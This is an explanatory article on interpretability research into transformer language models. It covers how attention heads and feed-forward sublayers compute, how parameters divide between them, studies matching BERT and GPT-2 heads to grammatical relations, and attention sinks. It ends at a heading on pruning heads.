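# What attention heads and lower versus upper layers do in transformer language models, and why feed-forward sublayers were studied less

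## Attention heads, layers and feed-forward sublayers: the basics

A transformer is a neural network that turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each word or word fragment, and revises them step by step to make a prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly every large language model since has been some kind of transformer. Engineers fix the architecture in advance, but training sets its numerical parameters, and nobody decides beforehand what any particular part will do.

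Between about 2018 and 2021, most interpretability research on language models studied two units: the attention head, which carries information from one word to another, and the layer, the block that repeats from the bottom of the network to the top. Researchers paid much less attention to the feed-forward sublayer, although it holds most of the parameters in each layer.

### One token through one layer

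To process the sentence *Mary pushed John because he took her seat*, the model first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a starting vector of $d$ numbers, in a table. The original design adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the attention formula alone does not account for word order.

Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer consists of an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer, and each sublayer computes a new vector and adds it to the existing one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus everything the sublayers below have added. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses this description.

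Now follow the token "he". Write $x_i$ for its vector as it enters the layer, and $x_j$ for the vector of any token in the sentence. An attention sublayer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. These produce three shorter vectors of length $d_h$, known as the query, the key and the value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

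The head takes the dot product of the query of "he" with the key of every token, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division keeps the scores from getting too large. If the components of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, so for $d_h = 64$ a typical score without the division would be around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push softmax into a region where training barely changes the parameters.

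The head's output for "he" is the weighted sum of the value vectors, which a fourth matrix $W_O$ converts back to length $d$:

$$\text{head}(x_i) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

If the head gives "John" a weight of 0.7, John's value vector is multiplied by 0.7 before it is added to the mixture. A head's attention map for a text is the table of all its weights $a_{ij}$ on that text. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of source token is separable from the choice of content, since $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the weights, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information is transferred. Two heads can therefore have identical attention maps and still transfer different information.

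The original paper describes the next step as concatenation: it places the heads' results side by side and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and show that the result is the same as a plain sum. So the residual addition for a sublayer with $H$ heads is

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}_h(x_i)$$

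This form is convenient for research, since one can delete a single term from the sum and leave the others alone.

The feed-forward sublayer comes next. In the notation of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which leaves out small constant terms, it computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_{u=1}^{d_m} f(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

Here $K$ and $V$ are matrices of $d_m$ rows each. These keys and values are fixed parameters, unlike the keys and values of attention, which the model computes afresh for every text. The dot product of the token's vector with row $k_u$ gives a number, the function $f$ (in the original design, one that replaces negative numbers with zero) transforms it, and the result sets how much of row $v_u$ goes into the output. Researchers call each of these $d_m$ intermediate units a neuron. The layer then adds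 the output to the residual stream:

$$x_i' = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FF}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Only the vector of "he" enters this computation. The sublayer can use information about John only if an attention head has already brought it into that vector, in this layer or a lower one. Each layer has its own two matrices, which it applies at every position in the text.

The formulas leave out layer normalization, an operation with few parameters that rescales the vectors to keep training stable. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that early transformers applied it after each addition, while modern ones apply it before each sublayer. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

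### Where the parameters are

In the standard design, the $H$ heads divide the residual stream's width $d$ equally, so each has size $d_h = d/H$. Combined across heads, the query, key, value and output matrices are each $d \times d$, which gives attention $4d^2$ parameters. The feed-forward sublayer has an inner width of $d_m = 4d$, so its two matrices have $4d^2$ parameters each, or $8d^2$ in all. The two-thirds figure in Geva and colleagues comes from dividing this $8d^2$ by the total of $12d^2$.

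BERT-base, the smaller of two models that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018), has 12 layers and $d = 768$. Each attention sublayer has 2.36 million parameters and each feed-forward sublayer has 4.72 million, for totals of 28.3 million and 56.6 million over the 12 layers. The feed-forward sublayers therefore contain two-thirds of the parameters in the layers, but only about half of the full model's 110 million, because the embedding table for its 30,000-token vocabulary accounts for about 23 million.

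Two later changes to the design affected this split. The first is the gated feed-forward sublayer, which has three matrices:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \big(\text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth variant of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second change is grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. This is mainly done to save memory, because a model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. According to *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026), each stored token takes 512 KiB in Meta's LLaMA 7B, which doesn't share heads, and 128 KiB in Mistral 7B, which does. Sharing also makes the key and value matrices smaller.

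The gate alone hardly changed the feed-forward share of a layer's parameters. LLaMA 7B has the third matrix, but all three are narrower to compensate, and the share stayed at 67 percent. Mistral 7B combined shared keys and values with a wider feed-forward sublayer, which raised the share to 81 percent.

A current example is Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model that Meta released in October 2026. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists 52 layers, $d = 6656$, 32 query heads of size 128, two key-value heads and an inner feed-forward width of 19,968. The count for one layer runs as follows:

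- The three feed-forward matrices hold $3 \times 6656 \times 19{,}968$, or 398.7 million parameters.
- The query and output matrices hold $6656 \times 4096$ each, 54.5 million together.
- The key and value matrices hold $6656 \times 256$ each, only 3.4 million together.

Muse Glimmer also has gated attention, which scales the output of the heads by a learned factor. If that gate is one more $6656 \times 4096$ matrix, attention has 85.2 million parameters per layer, and the 52 layers have 25.16 billion parameters in all, which is the total Meta reports. The feed-forward sublayers then hold 82 percent of those parameters.

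| Model | Attention per layer | Feed-forward per layer | Feed-forward share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (2018) | $4d^2$ | $8d^2$ | 67% |
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | $4d^2$ | $8.1d^2$ | 67% |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | $2.5d^2$ | $10.5d^2$ | 81% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (2026) | $1.9d^2$ | $9d^2$ | 82% |

Feed-forward networks hold an even larger share of the parameters in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many feed-forward networks, the "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.83 billion parameters for the larger model, of which 114.71 billion (98 percent) are feed-forward and 0.96 billion are attention. That share overstates the feed-forward work done on any one token, because the router selects only 4 of 128 experts. Roughly 3.6 billion feed-forward parameters are therefore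 active at a time, which is nearly four times as many as in attention. Parameter counts show how much of a model a study leaves out if it examines attention alone, though they don't measure how important each part is.

### The models that recur

Much of the early evidence on heads comes from translation models. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained transformers to translate English into Russian, German and French. In these models, an encoder stack processes the English sentence and a decoder stack produces the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer has an additional attention sublayer that draws on the encoder's output. Voita and colleagues focused on the encoder, which has 6 layers of 8 heads, 48 in total, and a width of 512.

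BERT-base is an encoder without a decoder. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined all 144 heads. Every token can attend to the words on both sides, so BERT cannot learn by predicting the next word, which would already be in its input. Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15 percent of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover them from the rest of the text, as a reader might fill the gap in *Mary pushed ___ because he took her seat*. They replaced only 80 percent of the chosen tokens with a special mask token, because that token never occurs when people later use the model. They replaced another 10 percent with random tokens and left the remaining 10 percent unchanged.

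BERT's second training task was to predict whether one passage followed another in the original document or came from elsewhere. This task explains two special tokens that appear constantly in studies of BERT's attention. [CLS] starts every input, and the model uses that token's final vector to make its prediction about the two passages. [SEP] marks the end of each passage. Both tokens are present in every input, and the training procedure never masks them.

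GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has almost the same dimensions as BERT-base: 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, $d = 768$ and about 124 million parameters. It differs in its training. A generative model learns to assign a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the probability of a whole text with tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$ is the product of these:

$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid w_{<k})$$

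To prevent a generative model such as GPT-2 from using the tokens it is trained to predict, its designers set the attention score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. If "John" comes before "he", then "he" can attend to "John", but "John" cannot attend to "he". In BERT, each can attend to the other. So a head that links pronouns to names has fewer options in a generative model, and a finding about one family may not apply to the other. This matters because earlier surveys, as Ferrando and colleagues note, focused mainly on encoder models like BERT.

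Today's open generative models, such as the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and gpt-oss series, are also first trained to predict the next token. They are far larger than the models in the early studies. Muse Glimmer has 1,664 query heads, and gpt-oss-120b has 2,304. Many of these heads can attend only within a limited window, which is 128 tokens in half the layers of gpt-oss-120b and 2,048 tokens in most layers of Muse Glimmer.

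### Surface, syntax and meaning

The early studies described heads and layers in linguistic terms, mostly by comparing them with labels that human annotators or parsing programs had attached to sentences. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) defines the main kinds of label, which the sentence about Mary and John can illustrate.

A part of speech is the grammatical class of a single word. For example, "pushed" is a verb and "seat" is a noun. A constituent is a group of words that forms a unit, such as the noun phrase "her seat" or the verb phrase "took her seat". A dependency relation is a labelled link between two words, one of which depends on the other. "Mary" is the subject of "pushed" and "John" is its direct object; "he" is the subject of "took", "seat" is the object of "took", and "her" depends on "seat" as its possessor. Linguists call the governing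 word in such a pair the head, a term unrelated to attention heads. Assigning these labels often requires the whole sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the example of "love", which is the subject in "love is blind" and the direct object in "greed can blind love".

Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. Mary, who pushes, is the agent, and John, who is pushed, is the patient. They keep these roles in *John was pushed by Mary*, even though John becomes the grammatical subject. Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same person or thing, here "he" and "John", and "her" and "Mary".

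Researchers sort linguistic information into three levels, which are surface, syntactic and semantic. Surface information needs no grammatical analysis. It includes the word at a given position, its neighbours and the length of the sentence. The surface-level patterns in attention that Clark and colleagues describe include heads that attend to the previous token or to [SEP]. Parts of speech, constituents and dependency relations count as syntactic, and semantic roles and coreference as semantic. The boundaries between the levels are loose. In the sentence about Mary and John, gender is enough to identify "he", but Tenney and colleagues also use sentences like *Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy*, where grammar permits either reading of "they" and only the meaning shows which is right. Papers also differ in how they use the word "semantic". Geva and colleagues,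 for example, apply it to texts that merely share a topic.

### The two questions of the early studies

Researchers asked what each head does, or, as Voita and colleagues put it, whether individual heads "play consistent and interpretable roles". They usually began by comparing a head's attention weights with the dependency relations in a parsed sentence. They also asked what information each layer's output contains. To test this, they took the vectors that leave a given layer and measured how well they could recover a word's part of speech or semantic role from them, often with a small classifier called a probe.

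Studies of attention heads left out the feed-forward sublayer because it has no attention weights and processes each token separately. Studies of lower and upper layers didn't isolate its effect, because the vector that leaves a layer contains the outputs of both sublayers added together. In 2020, Geva and colleagues still called its role "under-explored".

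## What attention maps show: positions, separators and grammatical relations

The quickest way to see roughly what a head does is to run text through the model and draw the head's attention map. From 2018 on, several groups did this systematically, first for translation encoders and then for BERT and GPT-2. Many of the maps were simple, with most of the weight on a neighbouring word or on a separator such as [SEP]. A smaller number of heads follow grammatical relations closely, and much of the work went into distinguishing them from heads that only track position.

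### Trees from single heads

In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained seven models to translate English into languages as different as Czech, Turkish and Chinese. Each encoder had 6 layers of 8 heads. The maps repeatedly showed attention to the word itself, the previous word, the next word and the end of the sentence.

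Raganato and Tiedemann also tested whether any single attention map contained a sentence's whole grammatical structure. In a dependency analysis, every word except one, the root, depends on exactly one other word, so the links form a tree. They treated a head's attention weights as the strengths of possible links, gave a standard algorithm the correct root, and had it find the maximum spanning tree, which is the tree with the largest total weight. They tested this on 1,000 English sentences with known trees and measured the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words attached to the correct governing word, whatever the label on the link.

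Trees from random weights scored 10.1, the best of the 336 heads scored 38.87, and a parser trained for the job reached 88.22. The most important baseline is a rule that uses no grammar and attaches every word to the next one, which scored 35.08. One head in the English–Czech model scored exactly the same. It had probably learned this rule, since the higher-scoring trees that Raganato and Tiedemann inspected linked each word to its right-hand neighbour.

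This result may understate how well individual heads track grammatical relations, because UAS averages over all relations. A head that is excellent at one relation and useless at the rest gets a low score.

### One relation at a time

Clark and colleagues therefore scored BERT-base's 144 heads on each relation separately. Their method has five steps:

1. Run BERT on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with grammatical annotation, and save every head's map.
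2. Turn the token-to-token map into a word-to-word map. BERT splits about 8 percent of the words in this data into pieces. If a head gives the two pieces of a word 0.5 and 0.3, the weight to that word is their sum, 0.8. For attention *from* a split word, take the mean over its pieces instead. The weights from each word then still sum to 1.
3. For each word, take the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP].
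4. Compare the predictions with the treebank. Do this in both directions, because a head could link an object to its verb or a verb to its object.
5. Compare the score with the best fixed-offset rule, which always picks the word a set number of places to the left or right.

In *Mary pushed John because he took her seat*, a head gets both direct objects right if "John" gives its largest weight to "pushed", and "seat" to "took". The best fixed rule for this relation picks the word two places to the left, which is correctly "took" for "seat" but wrongly "Mary" for "John". On the treebank, the rule is right 40.0 percent of the time, compared with 86.8 percent for head 8-10, the tenth head in layer 8. The rule does much worse because the distance from an object to its verb varies.

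In the relation that the treebank calls nn, one noun modifies another, as "stone" does in "stone wall". The best head for this relation, 4-10, scores 70.4 percent, but a head that always attended to the next word would score 70.2. Head 4-10 may well respond to grammar, but its score is not evidence that it does.

| Relation | Dependent word, in italics | Best head | Accuracy | Best fixed offset |
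|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | *the* seat | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | took her *seat* | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary | *was* pushed | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessor | *her* seat | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object of a preposition | on the *seat* | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun | *stone* wall | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject | *Mary* pushed | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
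| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Heads and relations do not match one to one. Head 4-10 is the best head for four of the fifteen relations that Clark and colleagues list, while no head is good at identifying subjects, a basic grammatical relation. The heads' links also differ from the annotators' conventions. In a phrase like "Mary's seat", annotators mark "Mary" as the dependent, but head 7-6 links the "'s" instead. Clark and colleagues counted the head's choice as correct and took the disagreement as a sign that the behaviour comes from predicting masked words rather than copying a human scheme.

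They also tested coreference, which usually spans longer distances. For each expression that refers back to something, they checked whether its main word gave the most attention to the main word of an earlier mention of the same thing. Head 5-4 did this 65 percent of the time. Picking the nearest mention scores 27 percent, picking the nearest mention with the same main word scores 52 percent, and a small rule-based system that also checks number, gender and person scores 69 percent. A single head therefore came close to the rule-based system, although the documents were cut to 128 tokens, which kept the possible distances short.

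In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on larger models, with 24 layers of 16 heads. They ignored the direction of the links and added a BERT with random weights as a control. For direct objects, the best head in BERT-large scored 86.4 percent, the best fixed offset 40.5, and the best head in the random network 12.9. The specialist heads therefore result from training, not just from picking the best of 384 heads. For adjectives, the gain over the best fixed offset was again small, 84.0 percent against 78.7.

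Their results for RoBERTa show that a better language model doesn't necessarily have attention maps that match grammatical relations more closely. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer on more data, and it does better on a wide range of language tasks. Yet its best heads match the treebank less well than BERT's on almost every relation. They match 69.3 percent of direct objects and 74.4 percent of determiners, while BERT-large's best head matches 96.3 percent of determiners.

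Htut and colleagues also built spanning trees, as Raganato and Tiedemann had done, and again no head produced trees much better than a baseline that links each word to the next, even though their algorithm received the correct root and the baseline didn't. They concluded that some BERT heads specialize in particular relations but none parses whole sentences.

The specialists can still add up to a parser. Clark and colleagues trained a probe whose only input was the attention weights of all 144 heads. It estimates the probability that word $i$ governs word $j$ as

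$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, a^{k}_{ij} + u_k\, a^{k}_{ji}\Big)$$

where $a^k_{ij}$ is the weight that head $k$ gives from word $i$ to word $j$, and training sets only the 288 numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$. This probe reached 61 UAS. A second version let the importance of each head depend on the two words involved, which it represented by fixed word vectors from an older method called GloVe. It could learn, for instance, to rely on head 8-11 when one of the words is "the". It reached 77 UAS.

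Only part of the probe's score of 77 comes from the attention maps. The same probe scored 30 on the maps of a BERT that kept its trained embeddings but had random weights everywhere else, so the probe can't do much by itself. A small network that saw only the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words scored 58, and the maps add 19 points to that. The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that grammar is spread across heads. Several heads can share one type of dependency between them, and in other cases many heads duplicate the same function.

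### Telling grammar from position

Words that stand next to each other are often grammatically related, so a head that tracks position will look somewhat grammatical whatever it does. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran into a very clear case in GPT-2 small. They took 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and computed, for each head, the share of its attention that falls on pairs of tokens in a dependency relation:

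$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum a_{ij}\, \text{dep}(i,j)}{\sum a_{ij}}$$

Here $\text{dep}(i,j)$ is 1 if the two tokens are in a dependency relation and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all pairs in all sentences. The highest score of any head was 0.42, for head 11 in layer 4 (counting layers and heads from 0). Vig and Belinkov also measured how much each head's map changes from one text to another, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the value for this head was 0.004. It attends to the previous token regardless of the text's content. In their corpus, adjacent tokens have a 42 percent chance of being in a dependency relation, which fully explains the head's score.

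The same problem affects Vig and Belinkov's findings about depth. The five heads that attended most to determiners such as "the" were all in the first four layers, while the five that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three. Attention spanned the longest distances in the deepest layers. Alignment with dependency relations was highest in layers 2 to 4 of a model numbered 0 to 11, which Vig and Belinkov call the middle layers, although that is rather low. Attention also spans the shortest distances in those layers, and across all heads, distance and alignment had a correlation of −0.73. The peak may reflect how far those heads reach more than what grammar they compute, and there's no way to tell without a fixed-offset comparison like that of Clark and colleagues.

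Some heads in the deepest layers look content-specific, and their patterns make sense for a model that predicts the next token. One attends from a comma back to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", where the model must predict the state. Another attends from the end of a long noun phrase to its main noun, which is a good guide to the verb that follows. A head in layer 5 attends to words in repeated phrases, about 14 tokens back on average. Researchers later studied similar behaviour in what they called induction heads. Vig and Belinkov found these patterns by looking at the sentences that produced each head's largest weights, and they note that most heads had more than one pattern.

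In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, but the search turned up heads that attend to the next or previous token. For a stricter test, they used FrameNet, a database of sentences with annotated semantic roles, and kept 473 short sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart. Two of BERT's 144 heads had average weights of about 0.20 and 0.21 on the annotated pairs, above the 99th percentile for all heads. If the percentile refers to the 144 averages, this is thin evidence, because the top one or two numbers in any list of 144 lie above the 99th percentile. Kovaleva and colleagues themselves call the evidence limited.

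By 2020 researchers had given attention heads many labels but had no common standard for assigning them. Voita and colleagues counted a head as positional if its largest weight fell on one particular neighbour at least 90 percent of the time, and as syntactic if it beat a positional rule by 10 percent. Kovaleva and colleagues used a neural network to classify images of attention maps. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) objected in *The heads hypothesis* that these criteria aren't comparable. They also objected to averaging a head's scores across sentences, because its behaviour varies and a few extreme scores can pull the average over a threshold that the head doesn't reliably meet.

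Pande and colleagues proposed one score for all roles. For each role and token, they defined a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. For a local head, the sieve is the token itself and the two on either side. For a syntactic head, it is the tokens that a parser links to the current one. The score is the average attention weight on tokens in the sieve divided by the average weight on all tokens in the input, so a head with no preference scores 1. They computed the score for 1,000 inputs and gave a head the role only if a statistical test rejected, at the 5 percent level, the hypothesis that its true mean score is 3 or less.

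The common score changed the results more than the test did. They report that only 1.8 percent of the p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95. A head whose average is above 3 but which fails the test must have a p-value between 0.05 and 0.5, so the test can have changed the result given by the plain average in at most 1.8 percent of cases. The common score let one head have several roles, and many did. They analysed BERT models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on four separate language tasks. On average, 71 percent of the syntactic heads were also local heads, and the syntactic and local scores were strongly correlated. About 73 percent of all heads had the role of attending to [CLS] or [SEP], and only 9 percent had no role.

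These percentages depend on a fairly generous threshold. In a 100-token input with three separators, a head exceeds a ratio of 3 if just over 9 percent of its attention goes to them. A head can therefore count as a "delimiter head" even if most of its attention goes to other tokens.

### Separators and the no-op

Kovaleva and colleagues tried to estimate how much of BERT's attention could be about language at all. They looked through maps from BERT and from versions of it that they had fine-tuned on seven tasks, such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and sorted them into five types:

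- Vertical maps have one or two dark columns, because every token attends to the same few tokens, mainly [CLS] and [SEP].
- Diagonal maps show attention to the previous or next token.
- Vertical and diagonal maps combine the two.
- Block maps occur with inputs of two sentences, where tokens attend to their own sentence.
- Heterogeneous maps have no fixed shape and change with the input.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 maps by hand, 30 percent of which were vertical, and trained an image classifier on them to label the rest. The heterogeneous share ranged from 32 percent on one paraphrase task to 61 percent on a task about duplicate questions. They treat this share as an upper limit on the heads that could carry linguistic structure beyond adjacency and separators. But a head that tracks determiners in English will often have a diagonal map, so the limit isn't strict. They also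 checked whether the vertical columns fell on linguistically interesting words such as nouns, verbs or negations, and found that almost all fell on [CLS] and [SEP].

Clark and colleagues had measured the same patterns in BERT before fine-tuning, on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one, mostly in the lower layers. Some heads, also mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so broadly that no word got more than about 10 percent, which made their output close to an average over the whole sentence. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. Each passage had two [SEP] tokens and usually 128 tokens overall, so an even spread would give them about 1.6 percent of the attention.

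Clark and colleagues proposed that the model spends half its attention on the separator token [SEP] because [SEP] serves as a "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs. Words that aren't nouns have no such verb to attend to, and they mostly attend to [SEP]. The researchers also considered whether [SEP] collects a summary of the passage for other tokens to read. In that case [SEP] should attend broadly, but more than 90 percent of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP].

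For further evidence, they computed a gradient, which measures how much the model's training error would change if one attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradient for that attention becomes very small, so attending slightly more or less to [SEP] makes almost no difference to the prediction.

This gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone. Raising the weight on [SEP] slightly adds a little more of the [SEP] value vector to the head's output, and the small gradient indicates that this vector has little effect. Moving the weight to other words could still do harm, because their value vectors would then contribute more to the output. A long dispute over whether attention weights measure influence at all began in 2019.

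### Attention sinks in generative models

Vig and Belinkov found a similar pattern in GPT-2, which has no [SEP] after every passage. On average, 57 percent of its attention went to the first token of the sentence, and for some heads the figure was over 97 percent. They called this "null attention" and left it out of their analysis. Later research on larger generative models called such a token an attention sink, meaning one that receives a great deal of attention although it contributes little. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, survey more than 200 studies of sinks and treat BERT's [SEP] as an early example. They report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads. A causal mask helps explain why attention goes to the first token, since it is the only one that every later token can attend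 to.

The usual explanation is that softmax prevents a head from giving every token a weight of zero. The head can still have almost no effect by giving nearly all the weight to a token whose value vector adds almost nothing.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, turned this into a theorem about a small artificial task. Each sequence starts with a fixed token and contains one trigger token. The model has to output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. If a one-layer softmax model does this with an error close to zero, then at every position except the trigger it almost always gives the first token an attention weight close to 1.

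The proof is by contradiction. If the head gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens at some ordinary position, the value vectors of those tokens would have to be close to zero, because the output there has to be zero. But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where the output has to be the average, and the average can't be computed from information that the matrix has removed. The weight therefore has to go to the first token, which the average leaves out. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs an attention mechanism that replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The weights then needn't sum to 1, and the mechanism solves the task perfectly with no weight on the first token. Small models that Ran-Milo trained on the task behaved as the theorems predict.

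The theorem applies to real language models only to the extent that their heads behave similarly, and some do. Ran-Milo cites a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and a head in Llama 2 7B that has varied attention patterns on computer code but concentrates on the first token on Wikipedia text. This behavior closely resembles what Clark and colleagues described in head 8-10.

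Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how Llama and Qwen models mark the first token as the place for unused attention weight, a process that begins in the feed-forward sublayers. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention changes its vector in the same way in every text. This pushes the vector towards a particular direction, and one or two early feed-forward sublayers respond to that direction by adding very large values, or spikes, to a few of the vector's coordinates. The token's position causes the spikes, rather than the word itself, since more than 98 percent of the vocabulary items in each tested model triggered them when placed first.

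Normalization then divides the vector by its length before the next attention sublayer. The few huge coordinates make the others negligible, so the normalized vector is nearly the same in every text. Its key is therefore nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that match this key by default. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in Llama 2 7B. The attention weight on the first token is low at first and jumps around layer 2, exactly where the length of that token's vector jumps.

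Sun and colleagues then trained models of 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time, to see which steps are necessary. Adding normalization after each sublayer cut the largest spike from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed their measure of how common sinks are, which fell from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. Sinks were even more common, at 73.9 percent, in a model with attention sublayers in place of all its feed-forward sublayers. So these models normally form sinks through their feed-forward sublayers, but they can learn to form them another way when those sublayers are absent. Head size had a much larger effect. The measure rose steadily from 4.1 percent with 8 dimensions per head to 46.0 percent with 128. Sun and colleagues attribute this to larger heads having more room to separate the sink's key from all the others.

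A gate that can scale down each head's output, depending on the current token, removed the sinks almost entirely and hardly affected how well the model predicted text. This fits Ran-Milo's account, because a head with a gate has another way to output nothing. A language model can therefore work well without sinks if it is trained without them, but a model that already has them can depend on them heavily. Su and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which a few experts produce the sinks. Deleting three of its 6,144 experts severely damages its performance.

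Some recent models are built with such alternatives. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next has gated attention, while gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned bias that absorbs the surplus weight. These changes make maps cleaner but not necessarily easier to interpret. In a gated model, a head's map can show large weights on the words of a sentence without showing that the gate multiplies the head's output by almost zero.

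### Twelve operations and few pure heads

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) examines what all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B attend to besides sinks. Oskin measured 102,400 positions in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each, taken from four novels. Sinks, defined broadly as the first 64 positions, newlines and any token that received more than 5 percent of a passage's attention, received 60 percent of the total. Oskin set these aside and sorted the remaining attention into twelve operations by where the attended token was. Function words such as "the" and "of" that were 65 or more tokens away fit none of the twelve.

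| Where the attention goes | Share of attention outside the sinks |
|---|---|
| The token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and tokens next to them | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotation marks and similar | 5.8% |
| Function words 65 or more tokens back (none of the twelve) | 17.3% |

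Roughly half of the attention goes to tokens at most 64 positions away. This share hardly changes with depth, ranging from 48 to 57 percent across the groups of layers, whereas Vig and Belinkov found more variation with depth in GPT-2.

Very few heads specialized in one operation. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. The median head's largest operation accounted for only 23 percent of its attention outside the sinks. Heads were also "off" less often than the 60 percent figure might suggest. The median head put at least 90 percent of its attention on sinks at only 3.8 percent of positions. Most of the time, then, a head puts much of its attention on a sink and the rest elsewhere.

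Oskin also spread the sinks' attention weight evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the layers tested, this did more damage than deleting the head's output altogether. This is what one would expect if sinks serve to keep other tokens out of the mixture, and it supports the part of the no-op argument that the gradients of Clark and colleagues could not.

The census is limited evidence against specialist heads like those in BERT, because none of its twelve operations is grammatical. If a head in Mistral found the verb for every direct object, its attention would fall on the previous token in some sentences and in the 2-to-8 band or a more distant band in others, so Oskin's method would class it as diffuse. The boundaries between bands also produce some of the mixing, since a head whose attention fades smoothly with distance falls into several bands at once. When Oskin merged the twelve operations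 into four broader families, 191 heads were nearly pure local heads, while the other 833 still combined at least two families.

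## What happens when heads are removed

An attention map can show that a head links objects to their verbs, but the model may work just as well without that head. In 2019 two groups tested this by switching heads off in trained models. Both found that the models didn't need many of their heads, but their figures differed widely, largely because one group let the remaining heads adapt and the other didn't.

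### Ranking heads, then pruning them with gates

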